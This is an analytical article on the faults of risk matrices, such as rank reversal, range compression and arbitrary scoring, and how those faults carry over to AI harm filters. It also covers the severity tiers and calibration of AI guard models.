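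For this reason Cox argues that organisations can't allocate money effectively using a matrix's categories. Talbot agrees, but considers allocation the risk manager's job rather than the purpose of a matrix. In his example, a leaking pipe makes an office kitchen floor slippery. The assessors first rate the risk of a minor injury as very low, then raise it to low when they find more than seven such incidents in ten years of records. Neither rating would make the leak a priority, but the company should still call a plumber because it costs so little.

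Rank reversal is a more serious fault, because the smaller of two risks gets the higher rating. Krisper retells an example from Cox that uses the military matrix. One machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably count as "frequent". The first machine is a medium risk because a one-ounce spill is negligible, and the second is a high risk because a ten-pound spill is at least marginal. But the first machine spills 840 ounces a week, or 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much as the second. Range compression on the frequency axis causes the reversal, since "frequent" covers both one spill a week and 840.

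Krisper also compares a car that leaks half a litre of oil a week with a plane that leaks 100 litres every six months. On his scales the car scores 6 and the plane 4. He puts the car's leak at about 100 litres a year, but half a litre a week is 26 litres a year. With the correct figure, the plane leaks nearly eight times as much as the car and still gets the lower score.

### When a matrix does worse than guessing

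Cox showed that a risk matrix can be "worse than useless" when probability and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that worse hazards tend to be rarer. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) describes his construction, which uses a 2×2 matrix and a set of hazards whose probability and severity always add up to the same number.

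Suppose that number is 0.75 and the matrix splits both scales at 0.5. A hazard is high if both values are above 0.5, low if both are below, and medium otherwise. Here are five such hazards:

| Probability | Severity | Risk (probability × severity) | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |
| 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.110 | Medium |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.135 | Low |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.141 | Low |
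| 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.090 | Medium |

Among hazards whose probability and severity add up to 0.75, every one rated medium has a smaller risk than every one rated low. Risk is the product of the two values, so it is largest when they are equal and shrinks as they move apart. It is 0.125 at the points where the rating changes from low to medium. If severity is evenly spread from 0 to 0.75, someone who ranks pairs of these hazards by rating, and tosses a coin when the ratings are the same, will be right 28% of the time, compared with 50% for tossing a coin for every pair.

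A negative correlation doesn't always have this effect. If the two values add up to 1.25 instead, the correlation is just as strong, but the ratings are now medium and high, and every high hazard has a larger risk than every medium one. The result proves that a matrix can do worse than chance, but not how often it does. That depends on where an organisation's hazards lie relative to the cut points.

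Negative correlations between frequency and severity are probably common. Vatanpour and colleagues point out that organisations try hardest to prevent the worst accidents, which makes them rare. They tested a matrix based on criteria from the UK's National Health Service on 12 infections that Canadian patients could catch from donated blood, using data from 1987 to 1996. The correlation was −0.81, so the conditions for Cox's result seemed to be met.

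The matrix nevertheless put the real infections in the right order, as those rated medium had higher risks than those rated low. Range compression was easy to find, since the risks in the low category differed by a factor of 1,000. Vatanpour and colleagues produced a reversal only by fitting a curve to the data and generating four hypothetical hazards from it. Two of these were rated medium with risks of 0.21 and 0.5, while the TT virus, with an estimated risk of 10, was rated low. The test is small, and the "true" risks depend on severity values that the researchers assigned by judgement, from 10 for the mildest infections to 100,000 for the worst. The results suggest that reversals are possible with realistic numbers but may be less common than Cox's example implies.

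### How arbitrary scores change the ranking

Many organisations number the bands and calculate a score for each cell, although the numbers are often only ranks. Wolters Kluwer gives an example from the UK Civil Aviation Authority's safety guidance, where the scores imply that a remote but hazardous event is twice as risky as an improbable but major one, a ratio that the definitions of those words don't support.

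In the study that the JPT article summarises, Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel examined how petroleum engineers use such scores. They found 527 papers that mentioned risk matrices and set aside the 120 published before 2000. Of the rest, 68 both recommended matrices as best practice and demonstrated one. Removing papers that repeated the same example left 30. Most of the matrices in these papers broke the rules for consistent colouring, and some had red cells that were less risky than yellow ones.

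In 25 of the 30 papers, a higher score meant a more likely or more serious event, while in the other five it meant the opposite. The choice of direction can change how the same hazards rank. Suppose that, on five-point scales, hazard A is almost certain but trivial, with a likelihood of 5 and a severity of 1, and hazard B has a likelihood of 3 and a severity of 2. Multiplying gives A a score of 5 and B a score of 6, so B comes first. If we reverse both scales, so that 1 is the worst score, A becomes 1 × 5 = 5 and B becomes 3 × 4 = 12. The lowest score now has priority, so A comes first.

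Thomas and colleagues also varied the width of the bands. The ranking depended on the widths unless the consequence scores were in ascending order, which is the more common choice. When it did depend on them, a small change in width could reorder the risks a great deal. They proposed a "lie factor" to measure how much a matrix distorts the distances between risks, but none of the 30 papers gave enough numbers to calculate it.

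Another arbitrary choice is whether to add the scores or multiply them. Talbot adds them in his sample matrix and writes that multiplying would produce the same priorities. But adding puts hazard A first, with a sum of 6 to hazard B's 5, while multiplying puts B first. Adding is the better choice, and much less arbitrary than it looks, when each band stands for values ten times as large as the band below. Moving up one band on either axis then multiplies the risk by ten and adds one to the sum of the ranks.

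*The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (Wall, 2011) discusses a US Army matrix with unexplained weights of 0.4 for likelihood and 0.6 for severity. An almost certain event with negligible consequences scores 2.6, the same as an unlikely event with serious consequences. Whether the two should score the same depends on how much the decision maker wants to avoid a serious loss. Wall therefore argues that colours and scores are meaningless unless the decision maker sets them. In his earthquake example, two officials could look at the same 20-year cost forecast and disagree about whether the risk is significant, because they differ on what counts as a loss.

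### Do matrices make real decisions worse?

Krisper lists 24 problems, from choosing which factors to rate through to making the final decision. Many are versions of the faults above, but some concern the people who fill in the matrix. A very unsure team and a confident team can put a hazard in the same cell, and later readers can't tell the difference. Vague band descriptions can also add development work. ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard, has one band for situations that occur a few times a year and another for those that occur once a month or more. An engineer has to decide where six times a year belongs. In a borderline case, moving down one band can lower the required safety level from D to C, which Krisper says halves the development effort.

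Krisper concludes that organisations should avoid matrices and use fully quantitative methods, but he acknowledges that several of his 24 problems also affect those methods. An analyst with a good simulation can still leave out an important factor, and someone has to choose the threshold for acceptable risk in both approaches. Feedback is also slow in both, because years can pass between an assessment and the accident it was about, and the assessors may have left the company by then.

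The slow feedback may help explain why there is little evidence on whether matrices improve or worsen decisions. Cox found little research that rigorously tested this. Thomas and colleagues found no published scientific study showing that matrices improve risk management, and argue that the burden of proof is on those who recommend them. However, the case against matrices consists mostly of theorems, constructed examples and surveys of bad designs. These do not measure whether an organisation had more accidents or lost more money with a matrix than it would have without one. A company that gives up its matrix might adopt a careful simulation, or it might go back to relying on the opinion of the most forceful person in the meeting.

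Defenders mostly value matrices for the discussions they produce. Talbot thinks a good discussion is sometimes more useful than the rating, and that most of the faults arise when people use a matrix on its own. He recommends combining it with precise descriptions of each risk, clear definitions of the bands and an estimate of the costs and benefits of each remedy. He writes that with good definitions, independent teams will probably reach similar rankings, though he offers no data on this. Vatanpour and colleagues also advise against abandoning matrices entirely, as long as people treat the results as only one input to their decisions.

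Cox doesn't call for abolishing risk matrices either. He concludes that they "should be used with caution, and only with careful explanations of embedded judgments", and Talbot quotes him as saying that they are too widespread and convenient to make stopping their use attractive. A 2023 review of risk-assessment techniques strongly recommended matrices to companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, because they are easy to use and help people compare and communicate risks. It also warned that splitting one risk into several narrower ones lowers the rating of each.

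### A matrix for weather warnings

Some of the faults can be fixed. Weather services in several countries use risk matrices to decide when to warn the public, and Taggart and Wilke (2025), of Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, propose a better design in *Warnings based on risk matrices*. They mainly compare it with the UK Met Office's system, in which forecasters tick one cell in a matrix of likelihood and impact to set a yellow, orange or red warning.

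Taken literally, the Met Office's matrix would keep the country under a permanent yellow warning, because some cells in the lowest likelihood band are yellow and the chance of severe weather always falls in at least that band. In practice, forecasters require some positive likelihood before they warn. Impact categories are also often vague, so two forecasters who assign the same probabilities could issue different warnings, and nobody can check objectively who was right.

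Assessing each severity category separately can also lead to a warning for the less dangerous of two forecasts and none for the other. Suppose a service issues a yellow warning when moderate weather has at least a 10% chance. In forecast A, moderate, severe and extreme weather each have a 9% chance. In forecast B, moderate weather has an 11% chance and anything worse has none. The service issues a yellow warning for B and no warning for A, although the chance of at least moderate weather is 27% in A and only 11% in B.

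Taggart and Wilke solve this by making the categories overlap, so that "moderate or worse" includes severe and extreme weather. The forecaster gives a probability band for every category instead of a single tick, and the service issues the highest resulting warning. In an example for Sydney, the forecaster thinks there is a 66% chance of more than 100 mm of rain in a day. That alone would justify a yellow warning, but a small chance of more than 200 mm raises it to orange. The lowest band on each axis never leads to a warning, much like the green cells in Cox's theorem, and a higher probability or severity can never lower the warning level.

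The costs of mistakes determine the probability thresholds, through the same formula as the best blocking threshold, B/(B + S). Taggart and Wilke imagine a town on a river. If the water rises above 3 metres, it floods a causeway, and the residents consider a missed warning about as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold is 50%. Above 4 metres the primary school has to close, and a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold falls to 25%. Above 6 metres the river breaches a levee and cuts off a third of the town, which makes a miss four times as bad as a false alarm and lowers the threshold to 20%.

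This design avoids Cox's main objection because the colours no longer stand for probability multiplied by severity. Each column is a separate yes-or-no decision, such as whether a levee failure is likely enough to justify a red warning. But the service has to define each category exactly and find out how the public weighs misses against false alarms.

The town can also grade its forecasters. At the 20% threshold, a forecaster loses 0.2 points for a false alarm and 0.8 for a miss. These penalties have the same ratio as the town's costs, so forecasters lose the fewest points on average by reporting what they believe. Taggart and Wilke prove that this still holds when the scores for all the thresholds are added up, whatever weight each threshold has.

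They tested the scoring on a million simulated days of temperatures, with fictional forecasters. The forecaster who had the best information and followed the rules lost an average of 0.066 points a day. Two others had the same information but used thresholds that were 5 to 10 percentage points too low or too high, and each lost about 0.069, or about 5% more. A forecaster who followed the rules but knew only the seasonal pattern lost 0.188, nearly three times as much as the first.

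In their paper, Taggart and Wilke tested the new matrix on real weather only once, using one day of rain from Tropical Cyclone Jasper, which hit Queensland in December 2023. They used readings from 177 rain gauges to compare three forecasting systems, all with the new matrix. A set of 51 forecasts from the European weather centre scored best, but all three systems missed most of the heavy rain on one stretch of coast. The trial didn't include the old type of matrix, so it can't show whether the new one leads to better warnings.

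## Which faults of risk matrices carry over to harm filters?

A filter that rates both probability and severity, and blocks on the result, works like a risk matrix with only two colours, block and allow. Google's enterprise platform has such a filter. Most other filters rate only probability or only severity, so the faults that Cox and others found in risk matrices don't apply equally to every filter. Some of these faults also do less damage in a filter, because it has a simpler job than a safety team with a long list of hazards.

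### Three rules on one graph

Each text is a point on a graph, with its probability score on the horizontal axis and its severity score on the vertical axis, both from 0 to 1. A blocking rule is a border that separates the blocked points from the rest.

A filter that uses only probability has a vertical border. It blocks every text to the right of the border, however mild, and allows every text to the left, however severe. The Gemini API works this way, and so does the enterprise platform when a deployer sets it up in the web console. Microsoft's Azure filter rates only severity, so its border is horizontal.

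The enterprise platform's other method blocks a text when either its probability tier or its severity tier reaches the deployer's setting. On the graph, the allowed texts fill a rectangle in the bottom left corner, and the blocked texts fill the area above it and to its right.

A deployer who uses expected harm blocks a text when probability times severity exceeds some limit. On a plot of probability and severity, the border between blocked and allowed texts is a curve that falls from upper left to lower right, like the curves of equal risk in Cox's argument.

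Suppose the straight lines are all at 0.5 and the limit for expected harm is 0.25, so that all three borders pass through the middle of the graph. Here is how the rules treat five texts:

| Probability | Severity | Product | Probability alone | Either tier | Product above 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | Block | Block | Allow |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | Allow | Block | Allow |
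| 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 | Allow | Block | Block |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | Block | Block | Block |

The top three texts have the same expected harm, but the either-tier rule blocks two of them. If texts were spread evenly over the graph, and the curve were the standard, this rule would wrongly block 35% of them and wrongly allow none. The rule that uses probability alone would wrongly block 17% and wrongly allow 8%. Real traffic is mostly harmless and clusters in the bottom left corner, so the true shares would be quite different.

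The either-tier rule has no misses here only because the corner of its rectangle lies exactly on the curve. If the deployer's limit were 0.1, a text that scored 0.45 on both scales would still get through, with an expected harm of about 0.2. The rule is weakest for texts that are fairly high on both scales but not at the top of either.

Whether the blocks in the top left of the graph are mistakes depends on what a severity of 0.9 means. If the top of the scale stands for instructions that could kill thousands of people and the middle for a nasty insult, the worst content is far more than twice as bad as the middling kind, and a deployer would want to block it even at a low probability. The either-tier rule does this. Multiplying the raw scores would let the text through, because on a scale that stops at 1, a text with a probability of 0.1 can't have an expected harm above 0.1.

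Google also lets deployers choose only one setting per category for both scales, so they can't block at medium severity while tolerating medium probability. It can also be hard to know which rule is in force. Google's manual gives the either-tier method as the default, but its *SafetySetting* reference page for programmers gives probability as the default when the deployer doesn't specify a method. For jailbreaks, the filter returns only one of the two scores, and the method determines which.

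OpenAI has used a scale that combines the two axes in nearly the opposite way. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), a study of training models to give a safe partial answer when they might otherwise refuse, a reasoning model grades answers on a four-level scale of severity and likelihood of real-world harm. OpenAI used these grades to compare models, not to block answers. An answer counts as negligible if the worst harm it could do is mild or if harm is extremely unlikely, whereas under Google's rule a high value on either axis is enough to block an answer. OpenAI's definitions overlap, because an answer that could do terrible harm but almost certainly won't fits both "negligible" and "high", which includes any answer with a high worst-case severity.

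### A reversal built from Google's scores

Rank reversal, where the smaller of two risks gets the higher label, is easy to construct with numbers from Google's manual. The two texts below are hypothetical, but each combines a probability from one of the manual's sample ratings with a severity from another, and keeps the tiers the manual gives those scores.

| Text | Probability | Severity | Product |
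|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.954 (high) | 0.091 (negligible) | 0.087 |
| Y | 0.716 (medium) | 0.434 (medium) | 0.31 |

At the "block only high" setting, both of Google's methods block X and allow Y, although Y's product is more than three times as large. The stricter settings block both texts, and no setting blocks Y while allowing X.

The products are only illustrative, because nothing in Google's documentation shows that a severity score of 0.4 means twice as much harm as one of 0.2. But the order of X and Y hardly depends on this. Y has the higher expected harm as long as its harm would be at least a third worse than X's, and any reasonable severity scale would put at least that much difference between "negligible" and "medium".

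A better objection is that the text with more expected harm doesn't always have the stronger case for a block. The formula for the best threshold counts a block as a loss only if the text was harmless. If the scores are calibrated, blocking X has about a 5% chance of being a false block, compared with 28% for Y. Y is then the better one to block only if its harm is more than about eight times as bad as X's. The raw severity scores differ by a factor of less than five, so "block only high" would order them correctly.

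The formula assumes, often wrongly, that blocking a mildly harmful text does no damage. For example, a comedy writer's script might contain a friendly insult. The filter may be correct that the insult is technically harassment, but the writer still loses the line. If a block does the same damage whether or not the text is harmful, the product is the right measure and the filter has blocked the wrong text. So X and Y show a clear reversal of expected harm, but whether they show a bad decision depends on how bad each outcome is for the deployer.

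Real ratings may rarely produce such pairs. Google's manual contains thirteen ratings with both scores, for four different answers. If we rank them by the product of the two scores, the order always agrees with the tiers. The matrix that Vatanpour and colleagues tested also ranked its real infections correctly. But the thirteen ratings come from a manual and are not a sample of real traffic.

In principle, any gate built from tiers of probability and severity will block some texts that have lower expected harm than others it allows. Cox proved that a consistent matrix needs at least three colours, because a red cell can't share an edge with a green one. A gate has only two outcomes, so blocked and allowed cells always touch somewhere. Google's rule also blocks texts in the lowest band of one scale if they are high enough on the other. Under the matrix theorem that Eight to Late explains,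 those cells must be green.

More steps in the border would bring it closer to the curve. Taggart and Wilke give each level of severe weather its own probability threshold. A filter could similarly block a text if the chance of at least moderate harm is above 50%, or the chance of severe harm is above 5%. This needs a separate probability for each level of severity, which the speech-to-text company AssemblyAI already returns for its content labels. Separate probabilities would also suit ambiguous texts better than a single severity score. "I'm going to kill you" is usually a joke between friends and occasionally a real threat, and an average severity wouldn't accurately describe either case.

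### Range compression

Filters compress ranges at least as much as matrices do. In Google's samples, probability scores of 0.000003 and 0.229 are both rated negligible, although the second is more than 70,000 times the first. In the blood-infection matrix, the risks that shared the lowest rating differed by a factor of 1,000.

Compression causes less trouble for a filter than for a safety team. A company that uses a matrix to allocate money has to know whether a loss would be $20 million or $50 billion. A filter only blocks or allows text, and nearly every deployer would allow texts with probabilities of 0.000003 and 0.0001. Compression leads to a wrong decision only when the deployer's best threshold is inside a tier, as it was for the children's tutor.

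The more serious loss of information about severity may occur in the score itself, before the vendor divides it into tiers. The score can't go above 1, so a text that could help someone poison one person and a text that could help someone poison a city may both score close to 1. The oil-company matrix whose top band began at $20 million had a similar problem, but here a deployer can't recover the difference by asking for the raw score.

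Cox's example of the two leaking machines, however, has no direct counterpart in a filter. A filter rates each text separately, so receiving hundreds of mild insults in a week doesn't affect whether any one of them deserves a block.

An international standard on risk assessment, which Vatanpour and colleagues quote, lists among the limitations of risk matrices that there is no way to tell how many low risks add up to a medium one. A filter's tiers have the same limitation, which matters when somebody has to judge a user's account or a long conversation as a whole.

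### Leaving severity out

The most serious fault of a probability-only filter is that it ignores severity, which even a crude risk matrix records. The military standard, for example, rates an improbable catastrophe as medium and an improbable nuisance as low. The Gemini API would give both the same label if they were equally probable.

A more precise score wouldn't make the filter account for severity. If a perfectly calibrated probability replaced the four tiers, the deployer could set the threshold at any value, but a text with a 20% chance of being a rude joke would still get the same treatment as one with a 20% chance of being a usable recipe for poison. Coarse tiers and the lack of a severity measure are separate problems, and a vendor can solve either one without solving the other.

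In its Gemini API guide, Google warns developers that text rated as probably safe may still do serious harm, and advises them to test carefully. Testing can help a developer choose the best probability threshold, but the threshold still won't account for how severe the harm would be.

How much a deployer loses by ignoring severity depends on how much severity varies. If every harmful text in a category were equally bad, the deployer could account for that severity when choosing the threshold, and a severity score would add nothing. Tiers also couldn't reverse the order of two texts in the category, because a text with a higher probability never gets a lower tier. Tiers can reverse the order when severity varies within a category or between categories that share a setting.

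### How far separate settings help

Suppose a deployer considers a missed piece of harassment as bad as a false block, and a missed piece of dangerous content nine times as bad. The best blocking thresholds are then 0.5 for harassment and 0.1 for dangerous content. If the deployer uses 0.5 for both, the filter blocks a message with a 0.6 probability of being harassment and allows one with a 0.4 probability of being dangerous. The expected harm of allowing the first message is 0.6 times the loss from a false block, while the expected harm of allowing the second is 3.6 times that loss.

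Separate settings solve this problem completely if the vendor has cut points near 0.5 and 0.1. All the main filters with tiers let deployers choose a setting for each category. A sample request in Google's manual turns the filter off for sexually explicit content and blocks hate speech rated low or above, harassment rated medium or above, and dangerous content only when it is rated high. The request only demonstrates the format, but being more lenient with dangerous content could make sense for some products, even though that category arguably includes the worst harms. In its guide to the Gemini API, Google suggests that someone writing video game dialogue might accept more content rated as dangerous. The threshold for each category can therefore reflect how bad a false block would be as well as how severe the harm is.

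In effect, the deployer replaces the severity of each text with the average for its category, though severity can vary widely within a category. *BingoGuard* (Yin, Laban and colleagues, 2025), which presents a guard model that predicts severity, describes a range of answers to the question of how to build a bomb. From mildest to most severe, they are a plain refusal, a discussion of why bombs are illegal and unethical, a general outline of the process, a step-by-step guide, and an answer that encourages the user and links to a source of materials. A filter might put the last three in the same category, each with a high probability.

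Yin and colleagues define four levels of harm for each of 11 topics, plus one level for safe answers. For invasion of privacy, discussing the subject is level 1, general instructions are level 2, detailed instructions are level 3 and instructions that someone could act on directly are level 4. Level 4 also differs from level 3 in covering harm to groups rather than individuals. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) similarly uses five tiers, from benign to extreme, in each of seven categories. Its tiers depend on how clear the harmful intent is, how complete the described action is and how many people it could affect, all of which are matters of degree.

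Neither study shows how much severity varies within categories and how much it varies between them. The levels are only ranks, so level 4 is worse than level 2 by an unknown amount. Ding and colleagues also chose their test texts so that half are benign and the rest are split equally among the other four tiers. This mix is useful for testing a filter, but it can't show how often extreme content appears in practice.

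Suppose that half of the harmful texts in a category are twice as bad as a false block, and the other half are 98 times as bad. On average they are 50 times as bad, so the best single threshold is about 2%. If the deployer could tell the two kinds apart, the thresholds would be 33% for the mild kind and 1% for the severe kind. With the single threshold, the filter wrongly blocks mild texts that have a 2% to 33% probability of being harmful, and wrongly allows severe texts that have a 1% to 2% probability. Most of the unnecessary blocks would affect people asking about things that could do little damage.

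A severity score lets a deployer separate the two kinds, but comparing severity across categories is difficult. The standard that Vatanpour and colleagues quote lists this as another limitation of matrices. Krisper gives an example from a method engineers use to study how products can fail. Its severity scale, from 1 to 10, ranks annoyances, failures of secondary functions, failures of primary functions and failures of safety together, although they are different kinds of consequence.

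In one sample of Google's severity scores, 0.221 for harassment is labeled medium, while in another, 0.285 for hate speech is labeled low. A jailbreak attempt with a score of 0.770 is also labeled medium. The cut points evidently differ between categories or between versions of the filter. This would be a sensible fix if Google adjusted them so that "medium" means roughly the same amount of harm in every category. But Google doesn't explain the difference, so a deployer can't assume that equal scores or equal labels mean equal harm.

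The settings are also coarse. Google's *Safety (Responsible AI)*, an overview of the platform's safety tools, acknowledges that the filters lack "fine-grained customization beyond threshold settings for predefined categories". Deployers with access to the restricted "block none" option can work around this by writing their own rules for the two scores. Gemini API users don't get the scores, so their only remedy is to adjust the category settings.

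### Where the comparison with matrices breaks down

A risk matrix usually depends on people's judgement. Wall describes experts who estimate a probability and a consequence, then decide which words fit. He cites research suggesting that people treat probabilities below about 5% as zero. Cox warns that different users may give opposite ratings to the same risk. A classifier applies the same procedure to every text, unaffected by fatigue or pressure from senior colleagues. Its errors are also easier to measure, because a vendor can run it on thousands of labelled texts, while a safety team might wait years for an accident to check its ratings against.

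Severity scores still depend on human judgement, however, because people wrote the definitions and supplied labels. Yin and colleagues had six annotators rate the severity of 200 answers, with at least three rating each answer. Their agreement was 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Ding and colleagues had a language model propose categories and severity tiers for people to check. The model and the people agreed on about 70% of prompts and 63% of responses. Even a perfectly repeatable severity score may reflect one group's reading of a rubric that others would read differently.

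The probability in a matrix is also the chance that something happens, such as a pipe bursting within a year, while in a filter it is normally the chance that a text belongs to a category. Multiplying the filter's two scores therefore gives expected harm only if the severity score accounts for how likely someone is to act on the text. Google's definition of severity doesn't clearly include that likelihood. OpenAI's grading scale includes the likelihood of real-world harm, but a grader reading a single answer has to guess it.

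The most helpful difference for filters is that they don't have to rank texts. Cox found that a typical matrix can reliably compare fewer than 10% of pairs of hazards, which is a serious fault in a tool for setting priorities. A filter only decides whether to block each text, so it doesn't matter which of two blocked texts is worse. The comparison matters only when one text is blocked and the other is allowed, and X and Y would cause a problem only at the "block only high" setting. A team that sends texts to human reviewers does have to rank them, so most of the criticism of matrices applies to that team too.

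An automatic filter is also at a disadvantage because it must either pass or block every doubtful text. A risk matrix has yellow cells for risks that deserve a closer look, and in Cox's theorem these cells separate the clearly high risks from the clearly low ones. A deployer can add a similar middle outcome by asking the model to try again or by sending borderline texts to a person.

Filters also avoid some of the trouble with arbitrary numbers. Many organisations multiply or add the ranks in their matrices, and the resulting priorities can depend on which they do. Google's either-tier rule avoids this arithmetic by acting on the higher of the two labels. But it treats "medium probability" and "medium severity" as equally good reasons for a block, and they are equal only because of where the vendor set the cut points. A deployer who multiplies a probability by one of Azure's severity levels,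 which run from 0 to 7, would fully reintroduce the problem.

### Does severe content get low probability scores?

Cox's worst case, in which a matrix does worse than a coin toss, requires the more severe hazards to be the less probable ones. According to the passage from Cox that Wolters Kluwer quotes, matrices can be "very useful" when severity and probability rise together. In industry, prevention helps make the worst accidents rare, but nothing similar should lower a classifier's score for severe content. If anything, a detailed and enthusiastic guide to murder should be easier to recognise than a borderline insult. Seriously dangerous information may be an exception, because people who want it have a reason to disguise their requests, and an expert answer may use dry technical language with no alarming words.

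The most direct evidence comes from Yin and colleagues, who tested seven models on 988 answers labeled by severity. The table gives the share of harmful answers that each of four models detected.

| Model | Level 1 (mildest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 (worst) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard2 | 8.5% | 39.7% | 73.4% | 65.6% |
| WildGuard | 6.5% | 50.0% | 86.0% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4o | 21.1% | 68.5% | 93.4% | 93.3% |
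| BingoGuard | 19.3% | 75.2% | 95.2% | 96.7% |

Detection rises steeply up to level 3 for all seven models, which is the opposite of what Cox's worst case requires. Part of the rise may reflect differences in policy, since Yin and colleagues note that other policies might consider their level 1 answers safe. Between levels 3 and 4, the detection rate falls for four models, most sharply for LlamaGuard2, which missed about a third of the worst answers. Yin and colleagues suggest that the older models' training data didn't represent the full range of severity. The probability scores were only weakly related to severity. So the condition for the worst case doesn't appear to hold for these models, but a high probability isn't a good substitute for a severity rating.

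There is no known comparable test of the filters that Google, Amazon and Microsoft sell. In the thirteen ratings in Google's manual, the probability and severity scores rise together. The seven with a probability below 0.001 all have a severity below 0.06, and the six with a probability above 0.1 all have a severity above 0.09. But most of these ratings are of lists of insults to the universe, and none is of severe text that is hard for the classifier to recognise, which is the kind that would matter most.

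## Are the scores behind the tiers calibrated?

The formula for the best blocking threshold works only with calibrated scores. A deployer who is willing to block up to four harmless texts for every harmful one would set the threshold at 0.2. But if only 2% of the texts that score 0.2 are harmful, the deployer blocks 49 harmless texts for every harmful one at that score. A score that is wrong by that much could easily lead to worse decisions than a vague label.

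### How to measure calibration

A guard model built on a language model normally answers with a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". To get a score, researchers take the model's probabilities for these two words and rescale them to add up to 1. If "unsafe" gets 0.03 after rescaling, the verdict is "safe" with 97% confidence.

A reliability diagram compares this confidence with the results. The tester runs the guard on labelled texts, sorts the verdicts into bands by confidence, and plots the share of correct verdicts in each band. If the guard is calibrated, about 75% of the verdicts with 75% confidence are correct, and the points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean that the guard is overconfident. (Ding and colleagues also call FlexGuard's scores calibrated, but they mean that the scores follow a severity rubric, not observed frequencies.)

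The expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number:

ECE = sum over all bands of (n / N) × |accuracy − confidence|

Here n is the number of texts in a band, N is the total, and accuracy and confidence are the averages for that band. Suppose a guard's verdicts fall into two bands. The first has 800 verdicts with an average confidence of 98%, and 90% of them are correct. The second has 200 verdicts with an average confidence of 70%, and 60% of them are correct. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 0.10, or 8.4%.

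The ECE depends on how confidence is divided into bands. For example, a guard might give 500 texts a harm score of 0.01 and another 500 a score of 0.09, when 9% of the first group and 1% of the second are harmful. Every score is off by 8 percentage points, but with ten equal bands the ECE is zero, because all 1,000 verdicts fall between 90% and 100% confidence, where the average confidence and the accuracy are both 95%. A deployer with a threshold of 0.01, like the children's tutor, relies entirely on differences between scores inside that band.

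Narrower bands would reveal the error, but they contain fewer texts, so chance inflates the ECE. With 20 texts in a band, even a perfectly calibrated guard would typically be off by about 8 percentage points, and the formula counts gaps in either direction as errors. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026), which compares AI moderators on identical texts, therefore pools all the test sets before calculating the ECE. Hu also compared bands of equal width with bands containing equal numbers of texts. For the six general-purpose models in the study, the two results never differed by more than 0.3 percentage points, so the choice of bands can matter less in practice than in the constructed example.

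A filter can have a low ECE without being useful. If half the texts in a test are harmful, a filter that scores every text 0.5 has an ECE of zero but doesn't separate harmful texts from harmless ones. In Hu's ranking of five models, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE, at 12.7%, but missed 54% of harmful texts, more than any other model. Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of 3% on harmful texts but 73% on harmless ones, because it flagged nearly everything with high confidence.

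The ECE also rises little more for a wrong verdict at 99.99% confidence than for one at 95%. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) also reports the log loss, which grows without limit as confidence in a wrong verdict approaches 100%. In the paper's tests, Meta's Llama Guard 4 and Nvidia's NemoGuard had nearly the same average ECE, 12.7% and 12.6%, but Llama Guard 4's log loss was more than three times as high, so it must have made some of its mistakes with near-total confidence.

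### What the tests found

According to *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection* (Vidgen, Staton and colleagues, 2020), Jigsaw used isotonic regression on Perspective's scores mainly to keep 0.8 a useful cut-off whenever it updated the model. If a new model gave a raw score of 0.6 to comments that the old one had scored 0.8, a new curve could map 0.6 back to 0.8 so that websites wouldn't have to change their settings. Many websites probably never looked at those settings, since 0.8 was the default in the commenting software that Coral's *Toxic Comments* guide describes.

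Vidgen and colleagues tested Perspective's scores on tweets sent to candidates in the UK's 2017 general election. They took 50 tweets from each 0.05-wide score band, 1,000 in all, and had five trained annotators label each one without seeing the score. Among tweets that scored about 0.7, a majority of annotators considered only about 20% toxic. Perspective's definition of its score as the share of readers who would find a comment toxic doesn't explain this gap. If seven in ten readers found each of those tweets toxic, a majority of five annotators would label about 84% of them toxic.

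The scores still ranked the tweets roughly correctly, with a toxic tweet scoring higher than a non-toxic one about 90% of the time. A website could have used Perspective as it was to review the worst tweets first, but a researcher who estimated the amount of abuse by adding up the scores would have got a figure that was far too high.

Guard models built on language models were also poorly calibrated. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine of them on 12 sets of prompts and responses. The average expected calibration error ranged from 11.4% for MD-Judge, which checks only responses, to 28.5% for the original Llama Guard on prompts. Most verdicts from Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had a confidence above 90%, but more of those verdicts were wrong than that confidence implied.

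Calibration was worse on jailbreak attempts. On one set of attacks, WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% (F1 combines the share of harmful texts that a filter catches with the share of its flags that are correct), but its ECE on the same prompts was 34.9%. Calibration also varied with the model that wrote the text. One guard built on the Mistral model had an ECE of 3% on answers written by Qwen and 30% on answers written by Solar.

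Liu and colleagues found that some scores depend on things that should be irrelevant. They had Llama Guard 3 classify a blank response, which can't be harmful. The guard gave it a 63% chance of being safe after a safe prompt but only 16% after an unsafe one, so its score evidently still reflected the prompt's safety.

More recent guards are not clearly better calibrated. In September 2026, Lek and colleagues compared 13 of them on seven datasets, and the average ECE ranged from 8.75% to 25.8%. Their own guard had the lowest. Unlike the others, it estimates how likely the text's words would be if the text were safe and if it were unsafe, then compares the two. The score therefore depends on the whole text, and a single alarming phrase has less influence.

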